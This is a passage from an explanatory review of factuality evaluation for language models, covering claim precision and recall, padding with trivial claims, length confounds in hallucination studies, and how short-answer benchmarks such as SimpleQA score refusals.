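QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen but had lower precision, which may only reflect a move along the same trade-off curve. R1 did worse than V3 on both measures, so a change in how much it said can't explain its lower precision. However, precision also depends on answer length, and even this comparison isn't matched for length. A single F1@K score would have hidden the difference between the two pairs.

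A raw count of supported claims has no natural maximum. Twenty might be plenty for one question and too few for another. The count also gives every claim equal weight, so a person's date of birth counts as much as their greatest achievement.

### Padding an answer with easy claims

A model can achieve high precision by saying little, but also by saying a lot of things that nobody would dispute. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write bad biographies. One style consisted of vague facts that are true of almost anyone, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, while its vague ones scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2's vague biographies scored 82.2%, although GPT-2 contains very little information about most of the people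 in the test.

Jiang and colleagues' repair, called Core, goes between the splitting and the checking:

1. List claims that are true of nearly every subject, for example that the person exists, breathes or is famous.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability *p* of each claim in the answer, given the obvious claims on the list. The claim's weight is −log *p*, so a claim that was almost certain anyway has a weight near zero.
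3. Choose the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Nearly all of the chosen claims must also follow from the text that they came from.
4. Check only these claims, and calculate precision from them.

Step 3 removes repetition, since two paraphrases imply each other and only one can stay. It also penalizes a model for asserting every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the two claims is true, so ordinary precision is 50%. Core would keep only the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false, and give the answer 0%.

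| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, vague | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, vague | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core works well here, lowering the scores of ordinary biographies by only about four points. The drop was larger on medical questions scored with SAFE, where Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3% and its vague ones fell from 83.6% to 4.2%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then added vague or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core.

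Facts can also be true and specific but irrelevant. In an early experiment that used such scores as a training reward, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer about having few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. These facts are neither obvious nor repetitive, so Core's basic weights would count them. An optional extra weight, which sets irrelevant claims to zero, should exclude them. Even with this weight, Core would give 100% to an answer containing only three informative true claims.

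### Lists of what an answer should contain

Min and colleagues give an example of an omission that precision doesn't capture. A short biography of Mary I of England says that she was queen and that she had earlier lost her place in the line of succession. Most of its claims are accurate, but it would puzzle a reader because it never explains how she regained her place, the central event of her life.

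To detect such a gap, an evaluator needs a list of reference facts that is independent of the answer. Several groups built these lists in 2025 and 2026. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced FactRBench, a benchmark for long answers that includes reference facts, so researchers can calculate recall as well as precision.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a set of source texts and calculate the share of their relevant facts that an answer covers. Unlike F1@K, this also produces a list of the missing facts. They tried three ways of finding them:

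- split the sources and the answer into claims, and test which claims imply which;
- turn the texts into questions, and compare the replies that the sources and the answer give;
- give everything to one language model, and ask it directly what is covered and what is missing.

When people checked 50 outputs from each method, they found 88% fully correct for the direct method, the simplest of the three, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the claim method. Dejl and colleagues then gave five open models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three web texts, and asked for comprehensive answers. The most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 83% of the relevant facts according to the direct method and 71% according to the question method. Qwen 2.5 72B came last on both, with 73% and 66%. The question method probably gives lower scores because it breaks the sources into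 finer details, so recall figures, like precision figures, are comparable only within one method.

Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically. They retrieve documents for each question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for importance to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, either counting all facts equally or weighting them by the ratings. They tested six models, all small or old by current standards. Among the results with equal weights:

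| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% |

LongFact's questions cover 38 topics and call for long answers. Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower. Length alone adds little recall once a model has covered the facts it knows best.

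Jafari and colleagues conclude that models have substantially higher precision than recall. Their table supports this for biographies and for a third set of questions, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The very low figures for biographies also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 25.9% for the same Llama model on the same kind of biography prompt, using VeriScore, which searches for each claim separately. Jafari and colleagues check claims only against documents retrieved for the prompt as a whole, and most of the claims that failed were absent from those documents rather than contradicted by them. Their precision therefore depends partly on how much the documents cover.

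### Open-ended questions and GAMUT

A flat list of required facts works badly for some questions. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, an answer with five good examples shouldn't lose points because the list names five others. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed around this problem. It has 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. Each question has about 15 checks, which a language model drafted from web sources and people then revised. Some checks require one particular fact, some ask for at least two items from a list of acceptable ones, and some test whether steps are in the right order. The paper reports that 98% of the questions need more than a list of separate facts.

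A judge model grades each check as met, partly met, missed or contradicted, for 1, 0.5, 0 or −2 points. The points are divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. The checks are split into three tiers of importance, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score. Under these penalties, a model with half the possible points gains from attempting another check only if it is at least about 70% likely to be right. This is a much stricter standard than F1@K sets for answers below its target.

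Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. The table breaks down the scores of four of the models. The last column is the number of contradicted checks divided by the number of checks the answer addressed.

| Model | Score | Missed | Contradicted | Contradicted, of those addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
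| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o contradicted fewer checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only because it addressed so few. When it did address a check, it was wrong more often than Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 also said less than Gemini, but it was wrong less often on the checks it addressed. It would take a matched comparison to tell whether Gemini could match Claude's error rate by keeping only its safest claims. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL have almost the same score, although GPT-4o missed more checks and Qwen3-VL contradicted more.

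Part of the shortfall comes from failing to recognize what is in the photograph. When the team named the subject in the question and removed the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 73.7%, but its answers still missed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped write the questions and checks, which may have favored it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge produced the same ranking, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the ranking, but the checks themselves could still give Gemini an advantage. GAMUT doesn't measure precision, because a false claim lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the checks.

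### What each score can show

The next table takes answer 2 from the earlier example, with 18 of its 30 claims supported, and changes it in four ways.

| Change to the answer | Supported / all claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 / 30 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Stop after ten claims, nine supported | 9 / 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Remove six unsupported claims | 18 / 24 | 75% | 0.82 |
| Correct six unsupported claims | 24 / 30 | 80% | 0.89 |
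| Add ten trivial true claims | 28 / 40 | 70% | 0.82 |

Precision shows how far a reader can trust a claim picked from the answer, but it ranks stopping early above correcting errors. The count of supported claims falls from 18 to nine when the answer stops early, but it doesn't change when false claims are removed, and it ranks the padded answer highest. F1@K ranks the first four rows sensibly if twenty supported claims is a reasonable target for the question. But it scores the padded answer as highly as the one without the six unsupported claims, so it needs a filter such as Core or a list of reference facts.

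A study that reports each answer's precision and its number of supported claims can omit F1@K without losing information, because readers can calculate it for any *K*. They can't recover precision and the number of supported claims from F1@K alone.

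## Controlling for length

Language models tend to make errors more often later in an answer. A model that stops sooner leaves out the part where errors are most common, so its precision can rise even if it has learned nothing new. How much precision rises depends on how steeply the error rate increases and on what causes the increase.

### Why longer answers are less accurate

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length by changing only the length requested. GPT-4o described 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A language model then checked each claim against Wikipedia, and against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89% of 786 sampled claims.

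Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The share of false claims in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were false, almost twice the rate in the 100-word version.

Much of the drop in precision happens right after the first sentence. In one set of biographies, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. The first sentence usually gives a person's occupation and date of birth, which a model is likely to know.

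Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which is that early errors cause later ones. They altered a detail in the opening sentence, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from the altered version. Precision after the first sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when GPT-4o continued from the original. A claim directly after a false one was slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation disappeared for claims further apart.

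Another explanation is that a long text is harder to continue accurately. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate however long the first section was.

The explanation that held up is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts, and compared the same two topics with the same total number of words. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains. If this explanation is right, a model that stops early mostly leaves out the facts it states least reliably.

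Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a much steeper decline in eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On one set of questions that call for long answers, about 21% of Qwen3-8B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and the rate nearly doubled by the end. Chakrabarti argues that bigger models are less reliable because their error rates rise by a larger percentage, 153% for Qwen3-32B compared with 14% for Qwen3-0.6B. But 63% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its rate could not double. Applying the percentage increases to the starting rates gives roughly 72% at the end of an answer for Qwen3-0.6B and 28% for Qwen3-32B, so the bigger model was more accurate throughout on these questions.

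Chakrabarti also gives errors a larger role in causing further errors. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. The difference between these shares is roughly the correlation between neighboring claims, which is therefore about 0.2, twice what Zhao and colleagues found. Neither correlation shows that one error causes the next, because a model can make several errors in a row about an obscure period of someone's life. The altered opening sentences test causation more directly, but only in GPT-4o.

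### Length as a detector of hallucination

If wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone should help identify them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on short factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

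| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore (variation in the model's internal states across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |

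Length matches or beats some purpose-built detectors, but the best detector outperforms it on both Llama and Mistral. The strongest length measures require ten answers to each question, and the one that works best on Llama is the worst on Mistral. The study counted refusals as hallucinations, which may help the length measures, since a refusal is often a full sentence when the correct answer is just a name.

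Some detectors may work partly by measuring answer length. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. An intervention that uses such a detector to choose between answers could end up choosing the shorter ones.

Length can also distort the grading. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference answer, consistently marked Mistral's answers wrong if they exceeded 100 tokens (about 75 English words), whether or not they were true. With a grader like this, a model that writes less would seem more accurate even if longer answers contained no more errors.

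### Four controls

Researchers have several ways to check whether an intervention's gain comes from shorter output.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut both outputs at the same point | The gain comes only from leaving out later text | Whether the intervention helps after the cut |
| Give both systems the same token budget | The baseline had permission to write more | Whether one system still stops sooner |
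| Count errors per 100 tokens | Errors fell only in proportion to length | Whether the model stopped before its worst part, dropped claims or added padding |
| Regress errors on length | The gain follows the usual relation between length and errors | Whether that relation holds at lengths that only one system produces |

All four adjust for words or tokens, not for content, so recall still has to accompany each of them.

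Wu, Zhang and Song (*Rethinking Visual Neglect*, 2026) used truncation to control for length when testing a steering method that adjusts how much a model relies on the image, its own knowledge and the text so far. They scored full captions of 500 photographs, then only the first 64 tokens of each. The table gives the per-caption rate without and with steering.

| Model | Full captions | First 64 tokens |
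|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 35.8% | 43.4% → 30.8% |
| Shikra | 61.0% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 32.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% → 36.0% | 38.6% → 28.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% → 38.0% | 30.4% → 28.4% |

Wu and colleagues describe the gain on truncated captions as substantial for all four models. But on Qwen-VL it is ten captions out of 500, and the per-mention rate rose slightly, from 9.8% to 10.0%. Nearly all of that model's gain came from text after the cut, where we can't use truncation to tell better descriptions from shorter ones.

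The result for LLaVA-1.5 is much stronger. If F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, recall in the first 64 tokens was about 66% without steering and 65% with it. So if most of its captions were at least 64 tokens long, the steered model made fewer errors while naming almost as many real objects in the same amount of text.

A shared token budget works like truncating both systems' outputs at that length. A 64-token budget makes the outputs equally long if both systems would write more than 64 tokens. But if one system usually stops after 35 tokens, the budget shortens only the other's outputs, and the lengths still differ.

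Counting errors per 100 tokens removes the effect of length only if errors are spread evenly. Let *h*(*t*) be the expected number of errors at token *t*. The expected rate for an output of *L* tokens is 100 times the average of *h* over those tokens. If *h* rises linearly, *h*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, that average is about *a* + *bL*/2, so a shorter output has a lower rate even when the model is the same.

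In the worked example, the twenty-claim baseline had two false claims among its first ten and six among its last ten. If each claim takes ten tokens, the full answer has 4 errors per 100 tokens. Stopping after the first ten claims halves the rate to 2 errors per 100 tokens.

In *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the rate of false object mentions per 100 tokens to defend DAC, a method that steadies a model's internal state when that state changes abruptly between layers or words. On LLaVA-1.5, DAC lowered the rate from 1.12 to 0.58 and shortened captions by 11%, from an average length of 99.7 to 88.9.

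Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not just due to shorter output, and a quick calculation supports them. Even if the error rate were proportional to caption length, making captions 11% shorter would lower it by only 11%, to about 1.00. But recall also fell, from 80.6% to 72.0%. DAC may have made the model leave out low-confidence objects, which would lower the error rate at any length.

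They also calculated the rate separately for each caption and averaged the results. This average fell from 1.03 to 0.66 with DAC. The pooled figures above give long captions more weight, and the pooled rate is higher than the average without DAC but lower with it. Longer captions therefore tended to have more errors per token than shorter ones without DAC and fewer with it, so the improvement was concentrated in the longer captions.

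Padding a caption with repetition also lowers its error rate. Wu and colleagues show a caption in which PAI, which strengthens attention to the image, made LLaVA-1.5 repeat that a pair of scissors was on a table with its handle visible. Each repetition adds tokens and a correct mention of scissors, which lowers both errors per 100 tokens and the per-mention rate. In their tests, PAI increased repeated phrases sixteenfold on LLaVA-1.5 and had the lowest per-mention rate of any method. Repetition may also explain why PAI's captions in Guo and colleagues' tests grew slightly longer but named fewer of the objects present.

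**Regression.** A regression can estimate how errors change with length and then compare two systems at the same length. Chakrabarti uses a related model to measure how errors change within an answer:

logit *P*(supported) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × position + *u*

Here, logit is the logarithm of the odds, position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end, and *u* is a separate adjustment for each answer. Without *u*, a model that wrote more about difficult subjects could seem to get worse with length even if only the subjects differed. To compare two systems, a researcher would replace position with length and add a term for the system. The estimate is reliable only where the two systems' answer lengths overlap.

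### A study of attention heads

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) illustrates how hard length is to control. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine how much each piece of the image and text counts toward the next word. Sandhu and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B for those whose attention to the image dropped around false object words. They switched off candidate heads one at a time to see how the probability of the false words changed, and selected the 32 with the largest effect.

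They intervened on these heads in two ways:

- **Training.** They adjusted only the 32 heads, using pairs of captions for the same image. The preferred caption was one written by a person for COCO, and the rejected one was the model's own caption with a false object.
- **An attention rule.** While the model writes, the rule measures what share of the 32 heads' attention goes to the image. If the share falls below 8%, the rule lowers the score of every object word. At its strongest, it cuts the odds of an object word by about 55%.

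The results come from 400 photographs that they had not used to choose the heads.

| Version | Per-caption rate | Per-mention rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Attention rule only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Training only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

The full method lowered the per-caption rate by 14 points, but also halved caption length and reduced recall from 78% to 70%. The attention rule on its own left length unchanged and lowered the per-caption rate by 6 points. Its effect on the per-mention rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

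The shortening came from the training pairs. COCO's human-written captions are shorter than the model's own, so the preferred captions differed from the rejected ones in length as well as accuracy. The model could therefore move toward the preferred captions just by writing less. Pairs of equal length would have prevented this.

#### What the random heads show

To check that the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues repeated the training on 32 randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 photographs, the per-caption rate was 40.0% with the random heads, about the same as for the unmodified model, and 10.0% with the selected ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads have a special influence on the captions, but it doesn't show that they improve grounding, because they might mainly affect when the caption ends. Caption lengths for the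 two versions would help settle this, but the comparison includes only error rates. It is also unclear why training the selected heads gave a rate of 10.0% on these photographs and 26.5% on the main set.

#### What the shared budget shows

Sandhu and colleagues then gave both systems the same token budgets.

| Budget | Unmodified: rate, words | Full method: rate, words |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0%, 49.5 | 21.5%, 27.9 |
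| 80 tokens | 36.5%, 60.8 | 23.0%, 29.6 |
| 128 tokens | 51.3%, 84.2 | 21.5%, 43.7 |

The full method's results at 80 tokens are identical to its main results, so the main comparison probably also had an 80-token cap. At 64 tokens, the method still had a lower rate than the baseline, but its captions were 44% shorter. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the test rules out only the claim that the whole reduction comes from generating less. But the test doesn't rule out even that claim, because a shorter caption has fewer chances to include a false object, whatever the token cap.

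They also point out that the relative improvement grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128, and suggest that the baseline drifts away from the image as it writes more. But the gap in length also grows, from 22 words to 41, so the figures would look similar if length were responsible.

Caption lengths match most closely when compared across different token budgets. The full method's captions averaged 43.7 words at 128 tokens, with a per-caption rate of 21.5% and a per-mention rate of 9.2%. The baseline's averaged 49.5 words at 64 tokens, with rates of 28.0% and 10.7%. The full method still has lower rates, but its per-mention advantage is only 1.5 points, and its captions are about six words shorter.

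A rough linear fit to the baseline's three results predicts a per-caption rate of about 25% at 44 words and 15% at 30. The full method's rate is lower than predicted at 44 words (21.5%) but higher at 30 (23.0%). The prediction at 30 words is shaky because the baseline's captions never averaged so few words, but it suggests that the method could do worse than the baseline at the method's own usual length.

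That comparison is the missing control. Sandhu and colleagues propose forcing the baseline to match the method's average length and having people rate the captions. Matching only word count could be unfair to their method, because its 30-word captions still named 70% of the objects present, and a baseline caption cut to 30 words would probably name fewer. Matching on recall, as Lee did, would show whether the method makes fewer errors for the same amount of useful content.

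Without that test, the recall figures are the best indication of the method's value. For every 100 objects present, the full method named about 8 fewer real objects and 7 fewer false ones. This is worthwhile only for a reader who minds a false object slightly more than they value a real one.

### Fewer errors at the same length

Chakrabarti's main experiment matches length much more closely. It tests whether a model makes fewer errors when a larger model from the same family helps control its word choice. The method looks for points where the larger model gives a possible next token a high probability and the smaller model gives it a lower one. Around those points, it makes the smaller model less likely to choose tokens whose probabilities differ between the two models by an unusual amount, in either direction.

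The method keeps the average disagreement between the models fixed, so that the larger model can't simply supply its own answers. The method intervened on only 16 to 48 tokens per response. Nearly all responses reached the 256-token cap with and without the method, so their lengths differed by less than 1%.

The next table gives the results. The share of unsupported claims is measured only over the part of the response after the method could first act. The last column is an estimate of supported claims per response, which assumes the same share holds for all the claims.

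| Model | Unsupported claims | Claims per response | Supported claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% → 21.9% | 8.5 → 8.2 | 5.3 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% → 12.8% | 8.5 → 7.7 | 5.5 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% → 8.8% | 8.3 → 8.6 | 6.4 → 7.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% → 39.4% | 7.7 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% → 21.6% | 6.7 → 6.2 | 3.1 → 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% → 11.9% | 8.3 → 7.9 | 4.5 → 7.0 |

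The share of unsupported claims fell by between 35% and 74%. The number of claims also fell in five of the six models, by up to 10%, although Chakrabarti says it moved in no consistent direction. This drop is far too small to explain the improvement. Even if every missing claim had been false, Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims would have fallen only from 34.6% to about 28%. The estimated number of supported claims rose in every model, so most of the gain looks like intervention A in the worked example, in which true claims replace false ones. Claim counts don't measure whether the new claims are as specific as the old ones.

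The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti tried several settings and picked the best one for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gain. He tested four of the six models on only 20 to 23 responses. For Llama 3.2 1B, comparing each response with its own unmodified version gives a drop of 25 percentage points, rather than the 33 in the table.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Chakrabarti selected places where a model had made two unsupported claims in a row and applied the method only between them. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, which Chakrabarti takes as evidence that the first error helps to cause the next. But the second claims were all chosen because they were unsupported, so some would probably have been supported if the model had simply written the passage again. For Qwen3-8B, the method prevented 33% to 39% of the second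 errors, but in that model's mixed answers, half of all claims after an unsupported one were supported without any intervention. Having the model rewrite the same passages without the method would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

The main result also depends on a larger model identifying, at every step, where the smaller one is likely to go wrong. Chakrabarti therefore presents the reduction as an upper limit on what this kind of control could achieve, not as a method ready for use.

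## Scoring refusals on short factual questions

When the right answer is a name or a date, a model can say much less only by declining to answer. Short factual questions are therefore the simplest place to study abstention, since almost every response is right, wrong or missing. They also show how much a model's score depends on how missing answers are scored.

### Three grades

SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind, has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so low scores are partly by design.

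A language model compares each response with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the response doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, and one that advises looking it up online is graded not attempted. Some vague answers also count as not attempted, such as "more than 50k" for a paper with 120,000 citations. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the grader on only two.

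### What each score does with a refusal

Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and *N* their total. If the chance of being right is above the threshold in the last column of the table, answering improves the expected score more than refusing does.

| Score | Formula | Answering helps above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c*/*N* | 0% |
| Share of wrong answers | *i*/*N* | Never |
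| Accuracy when attempted | *c*/(*c* + *i*) | The current score |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) | Half the current score |
| Correct minus incorrect | (*c* − *i*)/*N* | 50% |

Accuracy counts a refusal as an error, so it favors guessing on every question. Scoring by the share of wrong answers instead favors refusing, since a model can get a perfect score by never answering.

Accuracy when attempted is the chance that a given answer is right, which matters to a user who has just received one. But a model can raise it by answering almost nothing. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence filter. At its stricter setting, the filter released answers to only two of 2,000 questions. Both were right, so accuracy when attempted was 100%.

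The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. Wei and colleagues warn that it always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of being right. The actual threshold is even lower, at half the current score by the same algebra as for F1@K. A model with an F-score of 38% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 19% likely to be right.

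These differences change how models rank. The next table uses Wei and colleagues' counts for five models from 2024, and the last three columns are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Accuracy when attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.6% | 38.4% | −22.6 |
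| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 44.5% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.7% | 8.6% | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 22.8% | 9.2% | −13.6 |

GPT-4o does better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and F-score but worse on the other measures. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

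### Charging for errors

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score with an explicit penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error loses *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as for the reader who minds a false claim *L* times as much as they value a true one. Setting *L* = 1 gives correct minus incorrect.

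| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score at *p* = 60% | At *p* = 80% | At *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding refusals instead of penalizing errors. If an error earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, a refusal should earn *t*. *KGHaluBench* does something close to this by asking for three facts about a person or thing and giving one point for each correct fact, or one point for declining. A model that recognizes the subject therefore gains from answering if its facts average more than a one-in-three chance of being right. This threshold corresponds to *L* = 0.5.

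The choice of *L* can change which model ranks first. Of the eight models in Wei and colleagues' test, o1-preview scores highest at *L* = 1, but Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly, scores highest at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. All eight scores are negative at all three penalties, so a program that always declined to answer would beat every model.

A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the test. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are ambiguous or have a disputed answer. If the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of those, the model would score 94 out of 100 at *L* = 1, but only 70 at *L* = 9.

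### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that tests which count only right answers help to keep models guessing. (Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.) A refusal scores nothing on such a test, while a guess might score a point. Developers choose between training methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model say when it doesn't know can appear to make the model worse.

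"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's grading instructions could score a refusal below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Adding separate hallucination tests may therefore do little to reduce hallucinations while most of the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

More knowledge would reduce the problem but not remove it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts just after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Some questions, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, will stay unanswerable however good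 the model is.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The rule might be that a refusal earns 75% credit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Or it might be that errors carry no penalty and the model should give its best guess. Models can then be cautious in ordinary use without losing points on a test of factual knowledge.

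### Making a cautious model answer

Telling a model to guess also helps separate the questions it can't answer correctly from those it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then asked them again, this time telling the models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

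| Model | Instruction | Correct | Incorrect | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no instruction, GPT-5-mini made 56 percentage points fewer errors than o4-mini. When both models had to guess, the difference was 2.6 points. **Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's apparent advantage in truthfulness on these questions came from declining to answer.**

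Accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction. GPT-5-mini trailed o4-mini by 4.6 points when it was free to decline, which made it seem to know less, but it led by 1.6 points when it had to guess. Both differences are statistically significant. The two models therefore have nearly the same answering ability on SimpleQA, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, so 21.8% is probably a little higher than the share of answers GPT-5-mini knows.

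GPT-5-mini was more likely to decline when its answer would have been wrong, though. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, which raised the share answered correctly by 5.8 points and the share answered incorrectly by 55.9 points. If the instruction didn't change its accuracy on the questions it already answered, only about 9% of the withheld answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. That means it had withheld 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones.

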